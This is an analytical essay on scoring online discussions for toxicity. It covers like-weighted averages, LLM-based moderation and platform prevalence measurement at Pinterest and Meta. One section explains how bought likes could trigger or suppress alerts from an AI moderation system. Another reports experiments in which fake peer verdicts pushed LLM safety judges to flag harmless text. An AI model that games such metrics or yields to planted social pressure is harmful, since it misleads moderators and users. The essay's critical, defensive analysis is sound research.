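The case for giving popular comments more weight in a discussion's score is that a comment does more harm when more people see it, and comments with more likes have usually reached more people. Likes also show that readers approved, so a popular hateful comment is evidence about the audience as well as the author. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025), a study of hate speech on Twitter, similarly uses likes as a proxy for a tweet's impact.

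All of these claims are partly true, but each fails in cases that matter for moderation.

### Does harm grow with the audience?

A toxic comment at the top of a thread can make later comments ruder. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021), in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*. In 2018 they asked 2,200 Americans to write comments on news posts taken from Facebook. For a random selection of posts, people first saw the two real comments with the most likes. When those comments were extremely toxic, the average toxicity of what people wrote rose from 0.21 to 0.33 on Perspective's scale. Fairly civil comments had no significant effect. The more people who read a toxic comment, the more who might respond with ruder comments of their own.

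Popularity also seems to matter outside the thread. In *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*, Motte (2025) linked tweets by members of the US Congress to a large election survey. Voting intentions for a representative rose by 2.4 percentage points in the week after an unusually toxic burst of tweets, then fell back. The rise followed bursts that drew unusually high engagement and was concentrated among voters who got their political news only from social media.

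But some comments are dangerous even if few people read them. The arsonist's call for petrol and matches is dangerous if it reaches a few readers, and a threat against one person is dangerous even if it reaches only one reader.

A like-weighted average also ignores the size of a thread's audience, because it only compares comments within the thread. Multiplying every weight by 1,000 leaves the average the same, so a thread that 200 people saw and one that 200,000 people saw could both score 2.02. If harm grows with the audience, the natural measure is a total. EvoCorps partly makes up for this elsewhere. Its strategist also takes into account how much engagement a discussion is getting and deploys at least 1.5 times as many agents when engagement is high.

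### Do likes track the audience?

Researchers often have to guess how many people saw a post. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) had no data on which tweets people viewed. It assumed that everyone saw a fixed number, plus more for each retweet they made in the previous period. This is a reasonable workaround, but it can't identify people who read a hundred tweets and shared none.

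YouTube publishes both view and like counts for videos, so the two can be compared. In *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates*, Miwa and Sasahara (2026) studied 44,331 videos related to the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. Doubling a video's views was associated with about 78% more likes, and views and a few other factors explained 82% of the variation in likes on a logarithmic scale.

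The exceptions were large, though. Videos mentioning Shinji Ishimaru, the surprise runner-up, had about 990 million views, more than twice as many as those mentioning any other candidate. Yet they got 36% fewer likes and 41% fewer comments than other videos with the same number of views. By the same estimates, a video about another candidate, Sakurai, would get nearly three times as many likes as an equally watched video about Ishimaru. Likes can distinguish a video with a hundred views from one with a million, but they are a poor guide when the audiences are similar. The comments in a single thread may well have fairly similar audiences. (Comments could also behave differently from videos, which people often watch because an algorithm recommended them.)

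Likes also depend on when a comment was posted and where the site displays it. Suppose one reader in 50 likes each comment they see. If an early comment stays at the top and 6,000 people see it, it gets 120 likes. A later comment that only 50 people scroll down to gets one like. Readers liked the two comments at the same rate, but under the EvoCorps rule the early one has about 60 times the weight. When Kim and colleagues collected their data, Facebook often featured the most-liked comments, so a small early lead could grow. When that happens, the weights partly measure the site's ranking.

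It also matters whether engagement is measured by likes, replies or shares. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) lists likes and reposts for 1,045 accounts on X. Extremist accounts got about 4 likes for every repost, while gamer accounts got about 30. Weighting by reposts instead of likes would give the extremists nearly seven times as much weight relative to the gamers.

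### Do likes mean approval?

People like comments for many reasons besides sympathy for a mourner, and a like count doesn't distinguish between them. Readers might like an absurdly extreme comment because they took it as a joke. A like for "every last minister should resign" could express agreement with the demand or just solidarity with people whose homes flooded.

Embarrassment probably wasn't keeping many people from liking extreme content on X when likes were public. The study of the 1,045 accounts tested this using X's decision to stop showing the public who had liked a post. It compared accounts that might be embarrassing to like, such as extremists and politicians, with safer ones, such as singers and gamers. It also compared likes with reposts, which stayed public. Hiding the names didn't increase likes for the risky accounts. That makes likes a little more credible as a sign of what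 people think, although a post's author can still see who liked it.

Approval might also matter because it encourages people to post more of the same, but the evidence is mixed. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) analysed 110 million messages from the social network Parler. The number of upvotes on a hateful post didn't predict whether the same person's next post would be toxic. Over weeks and months, however, people's comments were more toxic when they were getting more upvotes.

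It is even less clear that the displayed number influences readers. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), showing engagement figures next to headlines had no significant effect on whether people believed or wanted to share the headlines. The headlines did not appear on a real platform, so the figures may have seemed meaningless.

### Hostile posts often get more likes

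If hostile comments tend to get more likes, an average weighted by likes will make a discussion look more hostile than an unweighted average would. Several studies have found this tendency, but its size varies greatly.

Motte collected about three million tweets that members of Congress posted between 2017 and 2022. Toxic tweets got about 17% more likes than other tweets by the same politician in the same week, or roughly 130 extra likes for an average tweet. This comparison also controlled for how critical a tweet was, whom it attacked, and whether it was sarcastic or emotional. Politicians who were already very toxic gained nothing from further insults.

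The effect was much smaller on TikTok. In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) studied 51,680 political videos and found that toxic ones got 2.3% more likes, comments and shares. They adjusted for the number of views, which Motte couldn't do. So perhaps much of the 17% comes from toxic tweets reaching more people, and only a little from readers being more willing to like what they see. Differences between the platforms could also explain the gap.

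In the older Facebook study, Kim and colleagues scored nearly 6.5 million comments on posts by 33 news outlets over eleven days in October 2018. Likes increased with toxicity up to about the 80th percentile, a Perspective score of 0.53, and then declined. Weighting by likes would therefore exaggerate ordinary rudeness and give less weight to the most extreme abuse.

In *Dialogues of Dissent*, hateful tweets got significantly more likes than tweets opposing hate, and hateful tweets that made a logical argument did better than emotional ones. A comment like the polite neighbour's could be very popular, and a model that misses polite hate speech would then give a low level to one of the most heavily weighted comments in the thread.

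The largest differences come from propaganda. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) found that toxic posts by Russian operations averaged 86 likes, shares and replies, compared with 28 for their other posts. In Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Catalonia, toxic posts got less engagement than other posts. Some of this engagement may have come from the operations' own accounts, so it may not reflect what the public liked.

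The effect on a weighted average follows from a simple identity:

weighted average = plain average + (covariance of weight and level ÷ average weight).

The covariance is positive when more extreme comments tend to have more likes, negative when they tend to have fewer, and zero when extremity and likes are unrelated. In the 20-comment thread, the covariance is 13.38 and the average weight is 9.45. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.42, and adding that to the unweighted average of 0.6 gives a weighted average of 2.02.

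For a simple split into toxic and harmless comments,

weighted toxic share = p × r ÷ (p × r + 1 − p),

where p is the true share of toxic comments and r is how many times as much weight an average toxic comment gets. The table applies the published differences to an imaginary discussion in which 10% of comments are toxic.

| Source of the difference | Engagement of toxic posts relative to others | Toxic share after weighting |
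|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos, Biswas and colleagues | 1.023 times | 10.2% |
| Tweets from Congress, Motte | 1.17 times | 11.5% |
| Russian state operations | 3.1 times | 26% |

Toxic posts typically attract more likes, but this is therefore a fairly minor problem. Even Motte's 17% adds only 1.5 percentage points. The effect would still matter to a researcher comparing two sites, or one site before and after a ranking change, because the weighted share could rise even if people wrote the same things.

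The 11.5% figure correctly describes what readers clicked "like" on, but it is too high, and so biased, as an estimate of how people in the discussion behave. *Beyond Likes* (2025) reviews a related criticism, that platforms treat engagement as a sign of quality even though emotionally arousing posts tend to get more of it.

### How many comments are really being counted?

Single comments with huge numbers of likes are a much bigger problem. In the 20-comment thread, the inflammatory comment has about 34 times the average weight of the others. The effective sample size shows how much this matters. It is the number of equally weighted comments that would give the same precision:

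effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights.

For this thread, the effective sample size is 189² ÷ (121² + 10 × 5² + 9 × 2²), or 2.4. The analyst reads 20 comments, but the score is about as reliable as a simple average of two or three.

This matters mainly because language models make mistakes when they assign levels. If the mistakes are independent and equally large on average, the typical error in the thread's score is the typical error for one comment divided by the square root of the effective sample size. If a model is typically off by half a level on each comment, the plain average will be off by about 0.11 of a level and the weighted average by about 0.32. Both errors are probably larger in practice, because a model's mistakes often go in the same direction.

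Suppose the popular comment is really a mild complaint at level 1. The model might have missed the irony, or scored it too high because it contains the word "you", which Yue and Vance found often makes models flag harmless comments. Correcting this one score lowers the weighted average from 2.02 to 0.74, which removes the alert, but lowers the plain average only from 0.6 to 0.5.

The score also changes as likes accumulate. The following figures keep everything else in the thread the same.

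| Likes on the inflammatory comment | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.12 |
| 60 | 1.56 |
| 120 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 |

An analyst could find the same discussion calm in the morning and inflamed in the evening, even if the only change was additional likes. That may be appropriate if the likes came from new readers, but it means that two threads can only be compared fairly if they are about the same age.

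A threat that nobody has liked barely changes the weighted average. A new level 4 comment with no likes contributes 4 ÷ 190, or 0.02, but the average rises by only 0.01 because the new comment also slightly reduces the weight of the others. The plain average would rise by 0.16.

### Buying an alert

Likes are easy to give, so they are easy to manipulate. With 60 likes on the inflammatory comment, the thread is below level 2 unless the model rounds up. Another 57 likes would set off an alert. Lin and colleagues created 200 malicious profiles for their simulation, more than enough to add those likes even if each account could like a comment only once.

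EvoCorps is supposed to react to attacks like this, so an alert caused by fake likes could be a success. But fake likes can also trigger an alert on a thread that isn't under attack. Someone who wanted to drown out complaints about the flood money could buy likes for the angriest complaint and let EvoCorps fill the discussion with calming replies.

Fake likes can also prevent an alert, so a group posting abuse could protect itself by liking harmless comments. In the original thread, 65 extra likes spread over the harmless comments would lower the score from 2.02 to 1.50, and 192 would lower it to 1.00. If the analyst counted every comment equally, fake likes could not raise or lower the score, but an attacker could still change it by posting more comments.

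### Gentler weights

A common response to extreme weights is to make them grow more slowly than likes do. Three simple versions are the square root of likes plus one, one plus the natural logarithm of likes plus one, and a cap that treats any number of likes above 10 as 10. Here is what they do to the same thread:

| Weight of a comment | Thread's score | Share of weight on the top comment | Effective sample size | Score if the top comment is really level 1 |
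|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 5% | 20 | 0.50 |
| Likes + 1 (EvoCorps) | 2.02 | 64% | 2.4 | 0.74 |
| Square root of (likes + 1) | 0.99 | 24% | 11.2 | 0.51 |
| 1 + log(likes + 1) | 0.69 | 12% | 17.4 | 0.45 |
| Likes + 1, capped at 10 likes | 0.65 | 14% | 15.3 | 0.37 |

All three make the score much less dependent on one comment, but they also bring it most of the way back to the plain average, and none would set off an alert. The choice of formula therefore decides the verdict here. The argument for weighting is that harm grows with the audience, but it includes no rate of growth, so it can't be used to determine which formula is right.

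With square-root weights, a very popular comment can still dominate. The inflammatory comment would set off an alert once it had about 3,300 likes. A drawback is that two comments with 60 likes each count for 42% more than one with 120, although the total number of likes is the same.

Logarithmic weights barely respond to large audiences. Even a million likes would bring this thread's score only to 1.06. These weights therefore don't suit anyone who believes that a viral comment is much more harmful than a moderately popular one.

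The cap removes any benefit from buying more than 10 likes for one comment, but it also treats a comment with 10 likes and one with 10,000 the same. The right cap depends on the site, since 10 likes might be exceptional on a local forum and trivial under a celebrity's post. An attacker can also get around it by posting more comments. If the single inflammatory comment became twelve, with 10 likes each, the capped score would be 414 ÷ 200, or 2.07, and the alert would return. (By then the thread really would contain twelve inflammatory comments, so an alert would be easier to justify.)

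None of these formulas deals with the threat that got no likes. Adding that threat would raise the score by 0.04 to 0.07, which is better than 0.01 but still far too little for anyone to notice.

### Can a like count change how a model reads a comment?

Besides setting the weights, visible likes might sway the levels that the model assigns.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested language models for this kind of bandwagon effect. Six models chose the better of two answers, sometimes after reading that, for example, 90% of people preferred one of them. The models changed their verdicts in 21% to 39% of comparisons after reading such a claim, compared with 8% to 14% when the researchers asked the same question again without one. GPT-4o was the most resistant and Claude 3.5 the least.

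Newer language models do much better. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with claimed majorities of 60% to 90%. They counted a model as biased if the claim clearly changed at least 5 in 100 verdicts beyond those that changed when the model was simply asked again. None of five current language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, was biased by this measure. But five of eight models that return probabilities instead of text were, including Jev, which Mazzoni and Failla had tested for moderation. Two of these models were built on Qwen3.8-27B and changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while Qwen itself changed 6. A site that replaces its language model with a cheaper model built on it could therefore bring the problem back.

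Choosing between two answers is quite different from grading a comment. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested a task closer to moderation. They used the same six small open models that Hu had tested for calibration, and six sets of safe and unsafe texts. Each model judged a text alone, then again after reading messages from six invented colleagues, who either all gave the wrong answer or all abstained.

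The models flagged 56.5% of the harmless texts when the colleagues abstained and 87.5% when the colleagues wrongly called the texts unsafe. A majority vote among the six models flagged every harmless text, because the models had all received the same misleading messages. One of these texts was "What's the best way to gut a fish?", which all six models had called safe when they judged it alone.

The severity ratings changed too. On harmless items from ToxiChat, the conversations drawn from Reddit, Mistral's average rating rose by 5.6 points on a scale of 0 to 10. The larger Qwen model's average rose by only 0.5, and OLMo's fell slightly.

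Under pressure from colleagues who disagreed, models switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time. The answer letters may explain part of this gap, since "unsafe" was option A in the published example and Llama tends to pick A regardless of its meaning. The commercial models that Hu and Qu tried varied a lot.

These results suggest that likes would have a fairly weak effect if a model treated them as a sign that readers found a comment acceptable. But the EvoCorps prompt presents likes on extreme comments as a danger sign, which pushes the verdict in the direction that the models readily followed.

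This is speculation, because none of these experiments used like counts. The colleagues in Hu and Qu's study gave explicit verdicts on safety, while a like doesn't directly indicate whether a comment is toxic. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) studied how a post's earlier engagement affects language models, but the models were playing social media users who decided whether to like, repost or quote it. The effect varied with how many posts the models saw and what they were told about other users' behaviour. None of these studies tested whether a moderation model's rating of how toxic or extreme a comment is changes with the number of likes shown.

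A researcher could easily run such a test by taking a few hundred comments, displaying each with 0, 10 and 1,000 likes, and having the model grade every version separately. Any consistent difference in grades between versions would be a bandwagon effect. Asking the model to explain its grades wouldn't be a good substitute. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models favoured answers labelled as recent or written by an expert, but rarely mentioned those labels in their explanations.

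In a simulation like EvoCorps, language models also play the ordinary users who give the likes. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines what happens when models' choices create the popularity figures that later models see. If the simulated users follow one another more than real people do, a few comments will collect a larger share of the likes than they would on a real site. A weighting rule that seems to work in the simulation might then behave differently on a real site.

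### Keeping severity and reach apart

Any weighted average has to set how much popularity counts relative to extremity. Under the EvoCorps rule, a level 3 comment with 39 likes adds as much to the sum as a level 1 comment with 119. It is hard to imagine evidence that this is the right rate. The result also doesn't show how much of it came from extremity and how much from popularity.

Reporting the two quantities separately avoids the need for a rate. For the 20-comment thread, a small table is enough:

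| Level | Comments | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 120 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

A moderator can see immediately that most of the discussion is harmless and that one inflammatory comment has 71% of the likes. If the arsonist comments, the bottom row changes from 0 to 1, however few likes the comment has. Miwa and Sasahara recommend something similar for political videos, where a single measure of attention would not distinguish being widely watched from being well liked.

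The site can then set separate rules. For example, it could send every level 4 comment to a person immediately, and a level 3 comment only once it becomes popular. These rules still need thresholds, but each one concerns something a moderator can understand and check. The main disadvantage is that a table doesn't rank threads. A site with a million discussions and ten moderators has to decide which to read first, and that probably means combining severity and reach.

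In that case, an advantage of concentrated weight is that it shows where a human check would help most. If a person confirms the level of just the most popular comment in the 20-comment thread, the typical error in the weighted average falls from 0.32 to about 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the plain average. This again assumes that the model is typically off by half a level.

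## How do platforms measure how much harmful content people see?

The case for weighting comments by likes rests partly on using likes as a stand-in for the size of the audience. A platform doesn't need a stand-in, because its logs record how often people saw each item. Some platforms use these logs to calculate prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking a given rule:

prevalence = views of violating items ÷ views of all items.

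Facebook (2019) compares measuring prevalence, or how much violating content people see, to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post seen a million times counts a million times as much as a post seen once. Prevalence includes violating posts that moderators removed too late, had not yet reviewed or wrongly left up, and posts that nobody detected. A count of removed posts would leave out all the violating posts that stayed up.

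Prevalence measures how much rule-breaking content people see across a platform, not how extreme a thread is. Suppose the inflammatory comment in the 20-comment thread got 6,000 of the platform's 10 million views that day. If the comment breaks a rule, it adds 0.06 percentage points to that rule's prevalence, however polite or rude the other 19 comments are. If it is nasty but allowed, it adds nothing. A view counts the same whether the reader liked or hated the comment, and whether the comment barely breaks the rule or calls for arson. Moderators therefore can't use prevalence to tell which discussion needs attention.

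### A day's sample at Pinterest

Platforms can't label everything people see, so they estimate the prevalence of harmful content from a sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year at the image-sharing site Pinterest. The system measures posts, but the same method would work for comments.

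1. The system lists every item that people saw that day, with its number of views and a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.
2. It gives each item a sampling weight: views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε).
3. It draws a sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items for each policy area, with probabilities based on these weights.
4. A language model reads the written policy and looks at each sampled item's images, title and text. It returns a verdict, a short reason and a confidence level.
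5. As in Threadsafe, Yue and Vance's audit method, the system corrects for unequal chances of selection. It divides each sampled item's views by the item's probability of selection.
6. It calculates prevalence from these corrected views, with a 95% confidence interval.

Pinterest sets both exponents, ν and γ, to 1, so the sampling weight is approximately views times risk score. The tiny number ε gives every item some chance of selection.

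Take an invented site with 10,000 posts, each with 100 views, and a sample of 1,080 posts.

| | Low-risk posts | High-risk posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on the site | 9,900 | 100 |
| Risk score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Posts in the sample | 990 | 90 |
| Violating posts in the sample | 1 | 45 |
| What each sampled post counts for | 10 | 1.11 |

The system is nine times as likely to pick a given high-risk post as a low-risk one, so each high-risk post in the sample counts for a ninth as much. (When the sampling weight is views times risk score, each sampled post counts for 1 ÷ risk score.) The sample has one violating low-risk post, which counts for 10, and 45 violating high-risk posts, which count for 1.11 each, so together they count for 60. All the sampled posts together count for 10,000, so the estimated prevalence is 0.6%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 46 out of 1,080, or 4.3%,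 which is about seven times too high.

The margin of error comes from how far each post pulls the estimate up or down:

margin = 1.96 × √(sum of (count × (label − prevalence))²) ÷ sum of counts,

where "count" is what a post counts for, and the label is 1 for a violating post and 0 for any other. Here the margin is 0.25 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 0.35% to 0.85%. A sample of the same size chosen by views alone would contain only six or seven violating posts on average, and the margin would be 0.46 points. In Pinterest's own data, using the risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts for the same number of labels.

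### Why the risk score isn't the label

When a risk score only affects which posts get a label, an inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Counting every post with a high score as violating would miss any violating posts that the scoring models miss, and these are the same models that help Pinterest enforce its rules. The count would also jump whenever engineers retrained a model or moved a threshold.

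Dobi and colleagues tested this on 300,000 simulated posts. When they made the risk score much worse at telling violating posts from harmless ones, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In the simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. At that setting, the system rarely picks low-risk posts, so each one it does pick has to represent a very large number of others, and the effective sample size drops to about 1% of the number of labels.

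The exponent ν controls how strongly views affect selection. With ν at 1, the system is 10,000 times as likely to pick a post with a million views as an equally risky post with 100, and a few viral posts could take up much of the sample. With ν at 0.5, it is only 100 times as likely. Unlike the square root of likes, which changed the 20-comment thread's score, this square root doesn't change the quantity the system estimates, because step 5 restores the full number of views. The drawback is that the viral post, if picked, then counts for 100 times as much as the other one. Softer weights can therefore make the estimate more or less precise, depending on the data.

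### When half the detections are false

The language model makes mistakes too, and they can badly distort the result when violations are rare. If the error rates are the same for all items,

measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence).

The table shows what happens with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Share of detections that are false |
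|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 1% |

When only one view in a thousand is of violating content, a false positive rate of one in a thousand nearly doubles the measured prevalence. At a true prevalence of 1%, the misses and false positives happen to cancel out, as they did at the threshold that Wulczyn and colleagues chose for Wikipedia. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts to keep false positives down, as long as recall stays high enough. According to Dobi and colleagues, few of the false positives are completely innocent, and most are borderline posts that policy experts place just inside the rules.

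If a platform knows its error rates, it can reverse the formula. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was originally meant for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

For the first row of the table, this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%.

The false positive rate is hard to measure accurately enough for this correction. If the model flags ten of 10,000 posts that people have judged harmless, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.16%. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, and applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the difference between the model's labels and human ones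 is nearly as large as the changes the system is supposed to detect.

The error rates must also come from a sample weighted in the same way as the main one. Suppose 1% of posts get half of all views, and the model wrongly flags 0.15% of the harmless posts among them but only 0.05% of other harmless posts. A random sample of posts would give a false positive rate of about 0.05%, but the rate weighted by views is 0.1%. Correcting with 0.05% would turn the measured 0.19% into about 0.15%, which is 50% above the true figure. Pinterest avoids this by sending human reviewers a random part of each day's sample and reweighting their findings with the same selection probabilities.

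For the same reason, Pinterest can't simply use the error rates from its expert-labelled test set, which *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the benchmark for its moderation decisions. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language model verdicts had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. If a 2.7% rate applied to everything people see, and 0.1% of views were of violating content, about 97% of the reviewer's detections would be false positives. The rate may not apply that widely, because the test set presumably contains many borderline posts, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

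As with reply depth, comparisons between countries or kinds of content can still be wrong if the error rates differ between them.

### Before anyone believes a rise

Pinterest's system alerts staff when a weekly average changes by more than a preset amount. With its usual number of labels, the smallest change it can reliably detect is 5% to 6.5% of a policy area's average prevalence. On the invented site with 1,080 labels a day, the smallest detectable change would be about 31%.

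Dobi and colleagues are especially suspicious of rises in measured prevalence, because false positives inflate the figures for rare violations. A few posts can also change the estimate substantially. On the invented site, removing the one violating low-risk post would lower the estimate from 0.6% to 0.5%, and adding a second would raise it to 0.7%.

To find days like this, the system repeatedly resamples the day's sampled posts with replacement and recalculates prevalence each time. About 37% of these new samples would leave out the violating low-risk post, so the estimates would vary a lot. The system also measures each post's influence on the estimate. After an alert, the language model labels the same posts again, and policy experts review the most influential ones it labeled as violating. Staff treat the rise as real only after these checks. If the labels are biased, staff estimate the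 error rates again, apply the correction and recalculate prevalence for the affected days.

An expert reviews popular posts that keep appearing as violations in consecutive samples. The expert decides whether the cause is an unclear rule, a new kind of threat or a mistake by the model, since each needs a different response.

These are good safeguards against a false alarm caused by one viral post. But if staff examine rises more closely than falls, they may accept a fall that occurred only because the model started missing more harmful content. On the expert-labelled test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 percentage points above a single human reviewer's, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points below. Switching from Gemini to Claude could therefore make a policy area look much safer overnight. The daily human checks should catch such a change, and Pinterest also tests every model update on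 the expert-labelled set.

### What moves Meta's figures

Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, but Meta publishes many of its own. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% of views on Facebook at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the increase to real-world events. Over the same period, adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits this decrease to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement.

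Outsiders can't easily check a platform's explanation for a change in prevalence, and a change in labelling can look exactly like a change in what people see. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), prevalence rose for nudity and graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better training for reviewers and changes to how they worked, which affected how they labelled the samples.

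Prevalence also leaves out the harmless posts that a platform removes, so Meta could bring it down to zero by deleting everything. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a useful second measure, and Meta began publishing it worldwide in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so by Meta's own count roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

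### Measuring comments from outside

Researchers outside a platform usually can't see view counts, so the University of Michigan's public metric instead estimates the percentage of comments on popular news stories that people would call hateful, offensive or toxic. *New social media tool measures hateful, offensive and toxic speech* (Hindi, 2024) announced the metric in June 2024.

The Center for Social Media Responsibility's *H|O|T Speech Metric* uses engagement to choose links, but not to weight comments. Each day, the researchers take the 1,000 links with the most engagement on Facebook and the 1,000 with the most on X. They keep the links to hard news and collect comments about them from Reddit, X and YouTube, using the same number from each platform for every link. A comment with 10,000 likes counts the same as one with none, so a few popular comments can't dominate the result, but the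 metric also can't show whether the toxic comments are the ones people read.

Perspective then scores the comments, and a calibration curve turns the scores into an estimate. The researchers made the curve by asking people to label a sample of comments and comparing the labels with the scores. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) describes a sample of about 1,150 comments from each platform, taken from August 2021. Suppose people labeled 2% of the low-scoring comments and 60% of the high-scoring ones as toxic. If 900 of 1,000 new comments have low scores and 100 have high scores, the estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%, or 7.8%. Simply counting the high-scoring comments would give 10%.

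YouTube consistently had the highest share of such comments and Reddit the lowest. The researchers saw no significant increase on X between October 2022, when Elon Musk took over the company, and June 2023, despite reports of more hate speech there. Their sample covers only comments on major news stories, so abuse could have increased elsewhere on X without affecting the metric.

The method assumes that a given score keeps the same meaning after calibration, which is risky over several years because Jigsaw updates Perspective without version numbers. Once Perspective closes, continuing the metric will require a different classifier and a new calibration curve.

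### A low average can hide a lot of harm

The main objection to prevalence is that an average over all views reveals little about the people who suffer most. Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Social Media Harm Abatement* that Facebook reported content violating its bullying and harassment policy in only 0.08% of views, yet 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds in a survey said that someone had bullied them in the past seven days.

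Meta (2022) reported the 0.08% for Facebook in the third quarter of 2022, while the survey was about Instagram in the summer of 2021. The gap is even wider in a fairer comparison, using Instagram's own prevalence for the third quarter of 2021, which Davis and Bhattacharyya (2021) put at 0.05–0.06% in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*.

Part of the gap arises because one measure counts views and the other counts people. At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who sees 2,000 posts and comments a week sees one violating item a week on average. If violating views were spread at random, 63% of people with that level of use would see at least one in a given week. A low prevalence can therefore still mean that most users see violating content.

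Harm can also be concentrated on a few people, which prevalence doesn't show. If 100 teenagers each see 1,000 items a week, and 100 of those 100,000 views are of bullying comments, prevalence is 0.1% whether every teenager sees one bullying comment or five of them see 20 each. And if an insult under a teenager's photo gets 30 views, prevalence counts the target's view the same as the other 29.

Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring user reach, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item. Treating the week as one day, user reach would be 100% for the first group of teenagers and 5% for the second. This would distinguish between the groups, but it would make the concentrated bullying look like the smaller problem. Reporting how many people saw a lot of violating content would be more informative.

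The definitions of bullying differ as well. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts bullying towards prevalence only when it can be recognised without a deeper understanding of the context. The survey's definition also included disrespecting people or leaving them out. Leaving someone out of a group may not produce any post that a reviewer could label.

### Asking people directly

Surveys count people instead of views, and let them judge the context themselves. The 11% comes from a 2021 Instagram survey, whose method became public through the court exhibit Instagram (2024). A random sample of users answered questions about five experiences from a list of 22, such as bullying, unwanted sexual advances and seeing self-harm. They could say that each had happened in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or had never happened. Users who reported a recent bad experience then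 answered questions about one of these, including how often it had happened and whether they had felt supported.

Breaking down users' reports by group and by where the harm happened can show patterns that overall prevalence can't. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls said someone had bullied them that week. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said this had happened in direct messages.

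Surveys also include people who never complain. In Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, a former Facebook safety executive told the US Senate that 51% of Instagram users reported a bad experience in a given week. Only 1% of them had reported the content, and only 2% of those reports had led to its removal. For every 100,000 users, that means 51,000 people with a bad experience, 510 reports and about 10 removals. (Many of these experiences wouldn't have broken any rule. Bejar recalls that well over 90% of the problems people reported before 2015 didn't, and that about half of the content behind teenagers' worst experiences looked harmless to outsiders.)

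Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called such surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). The criticism has some basis, because people misremember and disagree about what counts as an insult. The estimates also depend on how the responses are processed. Bejar's testimony gives an early figure of 21.8% for young teenagers who were bullied, about twice the 11% that Lubin and colleagues cite, and the same research team cut its estimate for unwanted sexual advances from 24.4% to 13%. Instagram also knew the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the survey. Even if the true share of bullied teenagers were half of 11%, it would be more than one in twenty every week.

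Lubin and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers are subjective and that content-based metrics probably respond more clearly to product changes. They recommend surveys as an outside check on prevalence, partly because regulators and researchers can run them without a platform's data. The University of Southern California's Neely Center already runs such surveys, with questions that companies previously used themselves.

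### Reach and speed in the law

EU and UK law both require platforms to consider how content spreads and how severe the harm could be. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks from their services, including how amplification and the "rapid and wide dissemination" of illegal content affect those risks. Section 9 of the UK's Online Safety Act requires services to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" illegal content could spread. Dobi and colleagues write that regimes like the Digital Services Act increasingly expect platforms to measure exposure, but neither provision requires them to use prevalence.

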